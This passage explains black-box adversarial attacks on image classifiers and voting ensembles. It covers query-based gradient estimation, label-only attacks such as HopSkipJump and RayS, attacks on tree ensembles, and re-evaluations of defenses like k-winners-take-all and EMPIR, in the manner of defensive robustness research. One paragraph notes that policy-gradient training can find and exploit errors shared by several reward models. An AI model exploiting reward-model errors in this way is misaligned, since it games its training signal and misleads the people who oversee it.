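The number of queries also limits these attacks. Even when σ equals the distance from a flat boundary, an attacker needs about 8,300 queries in 3,072 dimensions to bring the estimated direction within roughly 45 degrees of the true one. The attacker can still make progress over many steps with rougher estimates.

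### NES and SPSA

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, is this estimate with the queries taken in opposite pairs:

ĝ = (1/2σn) · Σ [ f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

The pairs cancel any constant in f, which would otherwise add noise. Each step takes 2n queries, and the attacker chooses n regardless of how many pixels the image has.

SPSA, or simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, replaces the Gaussian numbers with random signs. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), the attack draws a random list v of +1s and −1s, queries x + δv and x − δv, and divides the difference by 2δ. If f is smooth, the result is roughly the sum of all the slopes, each multiplied by its entry in v. Dividing by vᵢ leaves the slope for pixel value i plus the other slopes with random signs, which average out over many draws. The attack then takes a step and projects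 the image back into the budget, as PGD does. Gaussian numbers wouldn't work here because some are so close to zero that dividing by them gives an estimate with no finite average.

SPSA handles plateaus much as NES does, with δ in place of σ, because a sum of random signs is close to Gaussian along any direction that involves many pixels. *Adversarial Risk* reports that SPSA reliably produced adversarial examples, but it treats the choice among gradient-free methods as relatively unimportant.

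In the three-member example, SPSA can use only vote counts. With δ = 0.5, every possible query around (0, 0) gets three correct votes, so the estimated slope is zero. With δ = 1.5, the four possible queries get 1, 3, 2 and 3 correct votes, and the estimated slope is (−0.5, −0.167). Moving in the direction opposite to this slope flips the majority at distance 1.807, only 1% further than the nearest point where the majority is wrong.

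### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed *Square Attack*, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, to keep a random change whenever it improves the loss. The loss is the margin, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) defines as the true class's score minus the highest other score. The attack succeeds when the margin is negative.

Each proposal changes a square patch of the image at a random position. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes how the attack always uses the whole perturbation budget instead of moving gradually away from the original image. The patches are square because image networks apply convolutional filters, which respond to groups of neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues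 needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack under the ℓ∞ limit.

Square Attack only compares losses, so fine rounding of the scores has little effect on it. Vote counts have more effect, because a square that weakens two members without changing either label leaves the count the same, and an attack that keeps only strict improvements discards that square. The attack then progresses only when a single square changes a member's label. Large squares that use the full perturbation budget are more likely to do this than independent noise of the same size, because neighbouring pixels move together. A larger ensemble also helps the attacker, since nine members give more intermediate counts than three, and each member that changes its label registers as progress.

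| Attack | Queries per update | What it can do with vote counts |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 2 per pixel value; 6,144 for a full CIFAR-10 gradient | Almost nothing, because one tiny change rarely alters a vote |
| NES and SPSA | 2 per random direction | Estimate a slope if the noise is large enough to change some votes |
| Square Attack | 1 | Advance whenever a single proposal wins over a member |

### Using query attacks to detect masking

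According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), RobustBench flags an evaluation when Square Attack, a query attack, gives a lower robust accuracy than the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested versions of adversarial training that give more weight to the training images they rate as important. It used one-step and 100-step gradient attacks, SPSA and AutoAttack, all at 8/255. The methods tended to bring no improvement under SPSA, which the study takes as evidence that their gains under gradient attacks came from obfuscated gradients. One method, MMA, had the highest robust accuracy against some attacks on several datasets, but it had no advantage when the study counted only the most damaging attack for each method.

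A failed query attack is much weaker evidence. Pintor and colleagues point out that searching without gradients is harder and takes more computation, so the RobustBench flag can miss a flawed evaluation. They prefer to inspect the gradient attack itself. Their first check tests whether the gradient is zero or cannot be computed, which would catch a hard vote. Their second samples 100 points within 0.001 of the input and checks for large swings in the loss. A hard vote would normally pass this check, because its loss doesn't change over such a short distance.

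### k-winners-take-all

K-winners-take-all, a single-network defense designed to make the gradient useless, is the clearest test of these ideas on a real network. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) asked in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* whether they could build a network "whose adversarial examples are evasive rather than eliminated".

A layer keeps only its k largest activations. When a small change to the input swaps one of them for another, the first stops contributing to the next layer, the second starts, and the output jumps. Xiao and colleagues proved that such jumps become denser as layers get wider. They argued that BPDA would fail too, because an attacker would have to smooth every layer and the errors would accumulate. Training still works, since the jumps are sparse when the weights change and the input stays fixed.

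On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, Xiao and colleagues' strongest attack reduced an ordinarily trained network with their defense to 13.1% accuracy, compared with 0% for the same architecture with standard activations. With adversarial training, the accuracies were 50.7% and 43.6%. The only attacks they ran without the network's weights were transfer attacks, which are computed on a separately trained model. These did less damage than the gradient attacks, and Xiao and colleagues concluded that the defense lacked a familiar symptom of masked gradients. But transfer attacks are often weak, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, and nobody had tried querying the network itself.

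Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction and found plateaus so narrow that changing the input by less than 0.1% moved it from one to another. The gradient measures only the slope of the current plateau, not the jump at its edge. Their final attack averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at every step, with a standard deviation of 8/255, wide enough to span many plateaus. In 100 steps, it reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

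A network adversarially trained without the defense is far more robust than that. The defense undermined the training as well as the test, because it kept the attack from finding good adversarial examples, and a network can learn little from weak ones.

It is unclear whether this was a query attack. Tramèr and colleagues propose a black-box attack that estimates gradients from finite differences, and later call it black-box again. But the formula they print averages the network's own gradients at the noisy points, which requires access to the weights. Later accounts disagree. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a white-box attack with gradient averaging and treats the query attack as an untested hypothesis. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a software tutorial, describes an attack that only queries the model. The formula has features of both versions. It divides by σ, which is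 necessary when estimating gradients from loss values but not when averaging gradients. However, it adds the two terms of each pair, while the query version would subtract them.

Averaging gradients over noisy points can't work on a hard-voting ensemble at any σ, because the gradient of a step is zero at every one of those points. The average of f·u/σ, by contrast, is 0.108 at σ = 0.5. Averaging gradients can work on k-winners-take-all because its plateaus slope, and the average of many slopes shows a trend.

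Other evaluations of the defense support the main finding:

| Evaluation of k-winners-take-all | Robust accuracy claimed, or under the best ordinary gradient attack | Robust accuracy under smoothing or queries |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Pintor and colleagues, 100 images | 28% | 9% |
| Croce and Hein, Square Attack | 32.34% | 20.44% |

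Pintor and colleagues smoothed the loss by averaging it over 2,000 Gaussian points. They also ran more steps and fixed a common bug that makes PGD return its last image even if an earlier one succeeded, so the improvement did not come from smoothing alone. Their checks indicated that a longer attack would have lowered the 9% further.

Croce and Hein's result is the only one in the table that certainly came from queries alone. Their Square Attack stopped at 5,000 queries per image and left 20.44% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues evaluated the network about two million times per image and reduced accuracy to almost zero. An evaluator who had run only Square Attack would have been right to suspect that the gradient was misleading, but with so few queries would still have overestimated the network's robustness.

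### Policy gradients and reward models

Policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning, uses the same kind of estimate. A model with parameters θ produces an output y with probability π(y), a reward function R scores it, and the training follows ∇E[R(y)] = E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y) ], where both gradients are with respect to θ. If y is x plus Gaussian noise and θ is x, then ∇log π equals u/σ and the formula becomes the smoothing identity. The training never differentiates R, so it still works when R is the median or minimum of several reward models, as long as the sampled outputs receive different rewards. These rules can still change which outputs score well. With the minimum, overrating raises an output's score only if every model overrates it, and with the median of three, at least two must. Neither rule removes an error that all the models share, and training can find that error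 from the rewards alone.

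## Attacks that need only the final label

A decision-based attack uses only the model's labels, and the label never changes close to a correctly classified image. The attack therefore starts from any input that the model already misclassifies, however little it resembles the original image, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

The basic tool is bisection. In the three-member ensemble, the majority vote is right at (0, 0) and wrong at (3, 0). It is right at the midpoint (1.5, 0), so the label changes somewhere between 1.5 and 3. It is wrong at 2.25, which narrows the range to between 1.5 and 2.25. Ten such queries locate the boundary point (2, 0) to within 0.003. This point is 2.0 from the input, about 12% more than the minimum distance of 1.789. Bisection only finds the boundary along one line, and the attacks below differ mainly in how they look for a line on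 which the boundary is closer.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, presented the Boundary Attack as the first effective attack of this kind on large image networks. It is a random walk along the boundary:

1. Draw random pixel values until the model misclassifies the result. To force one particular wrong label, start from a real image of that class instead.
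2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original.
4. Keep the new point if the label is wrong there too. Otherwise go back and try again.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should stay on the wrong side. A much lower share means the boundary bends at that scale, so the attack shortens the step. The inward step shrinks as the walk nears its closest point, and the attack has converged when that step reaches zero.

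In the three-member ensemble, the attack can take a sideways step of 0.2 from (2, 0) either up or down. If it steps down, the vote becomes right and the attack discards the step. If it steps up, it reaches about (1.99, 0.20), where the vote is still wrong, and it can then move inwards from distance 2.0 to 1.914. On an image, half of the sideways steps may still leave the vote wrong, but they gain very little because a random step among 3,072 pixel values is almost perpendicular to the useful direction.

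The walk is therefore slow. In Brendel and colleagues' tests on a standard ImageNet network, it needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack needed 16,000 runs of the network and as many gradients. The two attacks found changes of similar size, though the Boundary Attack found slightly smaller ones on CIFAR-10. But Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that this comparison had fixed one parameter of the gradient attack. When they tuned it for each image, the gradient attack's average distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.101, against 0.150 for the Boundary Attack after 220,000 queries.

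Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial services from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, using only the names the services returned. A few images needed changes as small as those on the research networks, but most needed much larger ones, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

### HopSkipJump

When the Boundary Attack rejects a step, it learns which side of the boundary a point lies on and then throws the information away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use every answer to estimate the boundary's perpendicular direction, its normal. Each round has four stages:

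1. Bisect between the current misclassified point and the original to reach a boundary point x.
2. Query many points x + δu, where each u is a random direction of length one and δ is small, and estimate the normal from the labels.
3. Step from x along the estimated normal, into the misclassified region. If the label there is right, halve the step until it is wrong.
4. Bisect from the new point back towards the original.

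The estimate in stage 2 is an average over B queries:

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Here φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Directions that lead to wrong labels tend to point along the normal, while the rest tend to point the opposite way and are reversed by the minus sign. The components parallel to the boundary cancel on average. Score-based attacks make the same kind of estimate, but this one is made at the boundary, the only place where a hard label changes over short distances.

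The first round uses 100 directions, and the number grows with the square root of the round number. The attack sets δ to the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 images and straight-line distance, bisection takes about 18 queries at the recommended precision, so most of the queries go to estimating the normal. If the boundary is flat near x, 100 queries in 3,072 dimensions give a direction whose cosine with the true normal is about 0.14, eight times the typical cosine for a single random direction. Getting within 45 degrees of the normal would take about 4,800 queries.

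### One round on the three-member ensemble

At (2, 0), member 1 is wrong, member 2 is right and member 3's score is exactly zero, so member 3 is pivotal. Suppose the attacker queries the four points a short distance δ away along the axes. The vote is wrong at (2 + δ, 0) and (2, δ), and right at (2 − δ, 0) and (2, −δ). Adding the directions where the vote is wrong and subtracting those where it is right gives (2, 2), which scales to (1, 1)/√2. The true normal is member 3's direction, proportional to (1, 0.5). The cosine between the estimate and the true normal is 0.949, so the estimate is off by about 18 degrees.

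A step of length 1 along this estimate leads to (2.707, 0.707). This point is 2.798 from the input, further than the current distance of 2.0, but the line from it to the input at (0, 0) crosses the boundary closer to the input. Bisecting along that line finds the crossing at (1.769, 0.462), at distance 1.828. One round has therefore removed four fifths of the excess over the optimal distance of 1.789. HopSkipJump's own rule starts with a longer step, equal to the current distance, which here would give a distance of 1.793 after bisection.

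Four queries along the axes return the same diagonal whenever both components of the true normal are positive, whatever its exact angle. A further round from 1.793 would move slightly outwards, to 1.796. Random directions avoid this problem because their average approaches the true normal as the number of queries grows.

### What the convergence result covers

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that a version of the method converges. In round t, let the step be the current distance multiplied by t^(−q), with q between 1/2 and 1, and let r be the cosine of the angle between the boundary's normal and the line from the original image to the current point. Then

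1 − r ≤ c · t^(q−1)

for some constant c, so the angle shrinks to zero. The proof assumes two classes and an attacker who knows the exact gradient of the margin between their scores. The margin must be twice differentiable, its gradient must not change too abruptly, and the gradient must stay away from zero on the boundary. A second theorem concerns the estimate from labels. It shows that the expected direction approaches the true one as δ shrinks, but it does not say how many queries a complete attack needs.

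The theorem guarantees a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest adversarial example on a smooth boundary has this property, but a point that is merely closer to the original than nearby boundary points can have it too. A majority vote of smooth members also violates the smoothness assumption, but only at the corners of its boundary, where the pivotal member changes.

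### Turning a label into a distance

An earlier attack by Cheng and colleagues, OPT, searches for the direction in which the original image is closest to being misclassified. For a direction θ, they define g(θ) as the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified point in that direction, and they look for the θ that minimizes g. This distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, even though the label jumps between two values as the input changes.

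In the three-member ensemble, each linear member changes its label at most once along any ray from (0, 0). The majority changes when a second member does, so g is the median of the three members' distances, counting a member that never changes as infinitely far away. This replaces the hard vote with a function that is continuous but has kinks.

| Angle of the ray above the x₁ axis | Point where the vote flips | g |
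|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 0) | 2.000 |
| 26.6° | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.789 |
| 45° | (1.33, 1.33) | 1.886 |
| 71.6° | (1, 3) | 3.162 |
| 80.5° | (0.5, 3) | 3.041 |
| 90° | (0, 4) | 4.000 |

OPT estimates the slope of g by turning the ray slightly in a random direction u and measuring again:

ĝ = ( g(θ + βu) − g(θ) ) / β · u

It averages this over 20 random directions, with β = 0.005. Each value of g requires a precise bisection. Turning the ray at 0° upwards by 0.005 radians shortens the distance only from 2.000 to 1.995, so an error of 0.001 in each measurement could change the estimated slope by 40%.

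The successor attack *Sign-OPT* (2019) needs only one query to test whether a change of direction helps. The attacker queries the point at the old distance along the new ray. If the label is wrong there, the boundary is closer along the new ray. The query gives only the sign of the change in distance, but it avoids a bisection for each direction.

OPT also has a convergence proof. If the slope of g changes gradually, the number of rounds needed to bring the average squared slope below η² grows in proportion to d/η², where d is the number of pixel values. If g has kinks but no jumps, which is the more relevant case for a vote, the number grows in proportion to d²/η³. Neither version guarantees finding the shortest distance. In the table, g has a dip at 80.5°, where a small turn either way increases it. A search that takes small steps from there would stop at 3.041, 70% above the true minimum.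 HopSkipJump's long first step would carry it over the ridge beside the dip and reach 2.84.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for an attack direction without estimating a gradient. It is designed for the ℓ∞ limit and considers only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. It starts with all values moving up, then reverses the signs of one block of the image at a time, using ever smaller blocks. Before measuring a new direction, it queries the point along that direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the model still labels that point correctly, it drops the direction after that one query. Otherwise it bisects to find the new, shorter distance.

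On the three-member ensemble, the first direction, (1, 1), gives the smallest possible change, 4/3. The attack then rules out each of the other three sign patterns with one query. With enough queries, the attack always ends at a direction that no single sign change can improve.

Because RayS searches only along sign patterns, it can miss regions where the vote flips. Suppose one member fails when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2, another when x₁ − x₂ exceeds 2, and the third never fails. The vote flips just beyond (2, 0), but no sign pattern fools both vulnerable members at any distance, so RayS would find nothing. This is less of a problem for images, because among thousands of pixel values there are usually many where the same change pushes both members toward failure, and a sign pattern can use them.

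### Distilled networks

Defensive distillation offers a clean test because it hides the gradient in a known way. During training, the defense divides the network's raw scores by a large number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. It removes the division at test time, so the scores being converted are larger by the same factor, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish. Gradient attacks that had succeeded almost every time then succeeded only 0.5% of the time. Their success rate returned to nearly 100% when they were applied to the raw scores instead of the probabilities.

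Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two distilled networks and gave it only the top label. They report the median squared change per pixel value:

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.042 | Fails | 0.000025 | Fails |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 | 0.000013 |

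The reported figures are squared lengths. Taking square roots shows that distillation lengthened the Boundary Attack's changes by about 8% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 52% on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. The CIFAR-10 increase is not negligible, but the attack alone cannot show whether the boundary moved or the walk stopped further from the boundary. Either way, the distilled network still fails when an image's pixel values change by less than one 8-bit step on average.

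Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran HopSkipJump on both a distilled and an adversarially trained MNIST network. With 50,000 queries and a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel value, it succeeded on 99% of images against the distilled network and 11.0% against the adversarially trained one. A standard iterative gradient attack succeeded on 7.4% against the adversarially trained network. Since HopSkipJump rarely succeeded there under the same limit, its success against the distilled network, which masks its gradient, reflects nearby adversarial examples and not an unusually generous limit.

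### RayS as a check on robustness claims

Chen and Gu applied RayS to five published CIFAR-10 defenses at a budget of 0.031, using 1,000 test images and up to 40,000 queries per image. Two of the defenses were established forms of adversarial training, the standard one and TRADES, which balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness. The other three were newer variants reported to have higher robust accuracy. The gradient attacks in the table ran for 100 steps, with either the cross-entropy loss or a loss based on the margin between scores.

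| Defense | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | Square Attack | RayS | Average distance found by RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 0.040 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% | 0.029 |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% | 0.030 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% | 0.031 |

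Against the two established defenses, RayS did slightly worse than the gradient attacks, as expected for an attack with much less information. Against the newer three it did far better, and the ranking reversed. The last column shows how far the misclassified images that RayS found were from the originals. They were closer for the three defenses that had looked strongest. These distances are upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, so the newer defenses may be weaker still.

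Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, failed to reveal most of the vulnerability. Chen and Gu suggest, as a partial explanation, that scores can mislead a search. The model may assign the true class the same probability for two altered images, and so the same cross-entropy loss, even though another class is about to overtake it in one of them. Margin losses can also be a poor guide to which image is more promising. Distance to the boundary avoids this ambiguity, because of two images on the boundary, the one closer to the original is better. The results fit this explanation, since attacks that share a loss mostly gave similar figures whether or not they used gradients.

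The check works only if the label attack is strong enough. With the same 40,000 queries, HopSkipJump left sensible adversarial training at 66.6% accuracy, above the PGD figure, so it would not have exposed the defense. It left adversarial interpolation at 70.5%, below the PGD figures for cross-entropy but above those for the margin loss.

### Random forests and boosted trees

Tree ensembles have no useful gradient to begin with. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a pixel is darker than 0.3, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. A random forest combines trees trained on different samples of the data, while boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In both, the output is a sum of numbers that stay constant until the input crosses some threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it is for a vote.

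Thresholds also make it possible to compute r(x), the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the problem as a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers:

- Each threshold gets a variable that is 0 or 1, for the side of it on which the new input lies. Constraints rule out contradictions, such as a value below 0.2 but not below 0.5.
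- Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input ends there. Exactly one leaf per tree can be active, and only if the answers along its path agree.
- The active leaves' values must add up to the wrong class.
- Among all such combinations, the solver finds the one whose region lies closest to the original input.

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble ever outputs a given class is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The models they trained in practice were easier. They trained a model of 1,000 boosted trees and a random forest of 80 trees to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, with test errors of 0.25% and 0.20%. They then solved for the smallest change to each of 100 images that would alter its label, under four measures of distance.

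Both tree ensembles were the least robust models under every measure, below even linear classifiers, and negligible changes were enough to fool them when measured by total or straight-line size. The comparison with linear classifiers is reliable because the solver found exact minima for both kinds of model. For the neural network and one other model, Kantchelian and colleagues had only the best results of a gradient attack or a similar search, which could be well above the true minima. The gap between trees and neural networks may therefore be smaller than it looked.

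Label attacks can exploit the weakness of trees without using their thresholds. Cheng and colleagues ran OPT on boosted trees that read handwritten digits with 98.09% accuracy. The average straight-line distance between the original and altered images was 0.611 after 5,125 queries and 0.551 after 32,230. Against a convolutional network on the same digits, OPT's average distance was still 1.011 after 126,486 queries, and the tuned gradient attack's was 0.992.

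Label-only attacks can overstate robustness if the size of the change they find is taken as the distance to the decision boundary. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) reports one comparison in which HopSkipJump's changes were 8.36 times the exact minimum and Sign-OPT's were 13.93 times, measured by the largest change to any single feature.

Three one-question trees that decide by majority vote show how this can happen. The first is wrong when x₁ reaches 1, the second when x₂ reaches 1, and the third when x₁ reaches 3. The nearest mistake to (0, 0) is at (1, 1), a distance of 1.414. An attack that bisects along the x₁ axis lands on (3, 0), where the normal points straight away from the input. Stepping along the normal and bisecting back returns to (3, 0), so HopSkipJump stays at more than twice the minimum distance. A tree ensemble's whole boundary consists of flat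 faces like these, and each can trap a search that uses only nearby points. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* uses the trees' structure instead. Its attack lists the leaf that each tree reaches, then repeatedly moves to the best misclassified combination that differs in one leaf. It was 3 to 72 times faster than the label attacks and other approximate methods, and found smaller changes.

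Preprocessing the input can also increase how much an attacker must change an image to fool a forest. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright turned every pixel of a digit black or white before giving it to a random forest. With the cut-off at 0.1, slightly brightening a dark pixel was enough to flip it, and after 1,000 queries about 96% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within a straight-line distance of 3 from the original images. With the cut-off at 0.5, it took 3,000 queries to bring the median distance down to 3, and 25,000 to bring 99% of images within that distance. Over 91% of pixel values in these images lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, so with the higher cut-off, changing one of these pixels has no effect unless it changes by at least 0.4. Neither forest has a gradient, so the lack of one cannot explain why the second was harder to attack.

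Training can also move the boundary, though perhaps only under one measure of distance. Kantchelian and colleagues added fresh adversarial examples, each with up to 28 changed pixels, at every round of boosting. The resulting model withstood changes to a few pixels better than any other they tested, but it became easier to fool with small changes spread over the image.

### How many queries an attack needs

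Newer attacks need far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared three attacks on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the median of the largest change to any pixel value. The usual budget for that change is 0.031.

| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| OPT | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
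| HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

Chen and Gu report that, against another undefended CIFAR-10 network, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images with a median of 344 queries, and HopSkipJump succeeded on 99.7% with a median of 714. Defended networks take longer to attack, and RayS's results on the five defenses settled only after about 10,000 rounds. Forcing a chosen wrong label is also harder than forcing any wrong label. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median straight-line distance after 20,000 queries was 10.95 for a chosen wrong label and 0.84 for any wrong label.

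Such comparisons depend heavily on who runs the attack. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report a median largest change of 0.017 for HopSkipJump on an ImageNet network after 5,000 queries, so at least half of the images were well within 0.05. Chen and Gu allowed 10,000 queries on a network of the same design and found only 19.9% of images within 0.05. The test images differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. If a label attack gives a weak result, the evaluator should first try it on an undefended model.

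Rate limits slow these attacks without stopping them. In 2019, Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. At that rate, 25,000 queries take 14 minutes, and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take 11 hours. A provider could instead look for thousands of nearly identical images, which are unusual traffic. People who test their own ensemble face neither defense and need only computing time for their queries.

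### Noise and refusals

Randomness interferes with bisection more than with estimating the normal. Suppose a model returns a false label 1% of the time. An 18-query bisection then has a 17% chance of receiving at least one false label, and a single one can make the search discard the half that contains the boundary. Sending every query three times and taking the majority label reduces the chance of an error to about 0.5%, but triples the number of queries. Repetition doesn't help if the noise is a fixed secret function of the input, because the same query then always gets the same answer. The attacker would have to query slightly different points.

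The estimate of the normal is an average, so it tolerates some wrong labels. If each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the direction, the expected average is multiplied by 1 − 2p but still points the same way. Reaching the same accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many queries, which is about 1.6 times as many for p = 10% and four times as many for p = 25%.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright saw this pattern when they attacked region-based classification, a defense that labels many random points around the image with one network and takes a majority vote. Near the boundary the defense's label varies from query to query, which made the bisection unstable, so they made it coarser, stopping at 1% of the interval. With 2,000 queries the attack then succeeded on 82% of digit images when each pixel value could change by at most 0.3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries it was about as effective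 as BPDA, which uses the network's weights, so the noise had only slowed the attack a little.

They expected more from two other measures: limiting the queries a user can make near the boundary, and adding an "unknown" answer for inputs about which the model is unsure. An "unknown" answer still leaves a boundary, because an attacker can count refusals as failures and follow the edge of the region where the ensemble gives a wrong answer. For the three-member ensemble that answers only when all members agree, an attack can start at (3, 3), on the edge of that region and 4.243 from the input. The normal there points straight up. One HopSkipJump step of the usual length, followed by bisection, leads to (1.243, 3), at distance 3.247. The nearest wrong answer is at distance 3.162. Finding a starting point is the hard part, because an ensemble that refuses unfamiliar inputs may refuse random noise.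 The attacker can instead start from a real image of another class, which the ensemble labels with confidence.

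## EMPIR: a majority vote among networks of different precision

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) proposed EMPIR, a defense in which three image networks vote and two of them compute with coarsely rounded numbers, to make a classifier more robust with little extra computation. Rounding and voting each make the gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attacker has to get around both.

### Why low precision was expected to help

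An ordinary network stores its weights, and the activations it passes between layers, as 32-bit numbers. A quantised network uses far fewer bits, which saves memory and energy. With k bits, EMPIR rounds a value a between 0 and 1 to

q(a) = round( (2ᵏ − 1) · a ) / (2ᵏ − 1)

With two bits, the only possible results are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Weights go through the same formula after rescaling.

Earlier studies had found that quantised networks were more accurate under attack. One proposed explanation was that rounding keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the output. For example, if activations are rounded to the nearest third, 0.30 and 0.40 both become 1/3. But rounding can also magnify a change, since an activation that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 jumps from 1/3 to 2/3. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness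 for Embedded Neural Networks*, cite work that found both effects, depending on the size of the change and the number of bits.

Sen and colleagues found the same in networks that classify handwritten digits. Under a one-step gradient attack, networks with fewer bits kept more of their accuracy, but they did worse on unaltered images. The same trade-off appeared on two benchmarks under Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack. EMPIR therefore adds a full-precision network to protect accuracy on unaltered images. For CIFAR-10, the other two members have 2-bit activations, one with 4-bit weights and the other with 2-bit. Together they add about 19% to the storage. All three members have the same layout, and Sen and colleagues relied on different random starting weights to make them diverse.

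The EMPIR paper compared voting with averaging the members' probabilities, and voting did better under attack for ensembles of more than two networks. The attacks followed gradients, so voting would do better in this comparison even if it only made the gradient less useful.

### The original tests

A gradient attack on EMPIR needs substitutes for the gradients of the rounding step and the vote. Tramèr and colleagues found a BPDA-style approximation for the rounding in EMPIR's code. The usual choice for quantised networks is the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as if it left the value unchanged. Training a quantised network also requires such an approximation.

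A better approximation can make the attack much stronger. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) attacked thermometer encoding at a budget of 4/255 with different substitutes for the encoding step. Accuracy was 18.5% when the substitute was the identity and 3.7% when it was a small two-layer network.

To attack the vote, Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of the members that had voted for the winning class. This works well on the three-member linear example. The attack follows the average of all three gradients until member 1 is wrong, then the average for members 2 and 3 only, and flips the vote at a distance of 1.869, less than 5% further than necessary.

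They tested EMPIR on CIFAR-10 with four attacks. The first three had a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one:

| Attack | Undefended network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.54% | 72.56% |
| One gradient step | 10.28% | 20.45% |
| Basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) | 11.97% | 24.59% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 10.69% | 13.55% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, no fixed budget | 13.38% | 48.51% |

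Sen and colleagues report an average gain of 15.2 percentage points across the four attacks. But robust accuracy is at most the lowest figure in each column, and the gain in that figure is only about three points.

The table also shows two warning signs of masked gradients. A single-step attack lowered EMPIR's accuracy more than the basic iterative method did in 40 steps. And Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest successful change with no limit on its size, left almost half of the images correctly classified. That attack ran for only 50 iterations and failed on some images even against the undefended network, so it was also too short. The random start lowered EMPIR's accuracy by 11 points but the undefended network's by only one, which also suggests that the gradient at the original image was a poor guide.

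### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues expected that following the gradient of the whole ensemble would be enough, provided the gradient passed correctly through the rounded layers. They began with the simplest loss they could think of:

1. Run the image through all three members and take their probability vectors p₁, p₂ and p₃.
2. Average the vectors class by class to get p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3.
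3. Compute the cross-entropy loss of the average, −log p̄ᵧ, where y is the true class.
4. Run 100 steps of PGD to increase this loss.

This reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. The original paper had reported 13.5% at 0.1. Any change allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so the true accuracy at 0.1 can't be more than about 1.5%.

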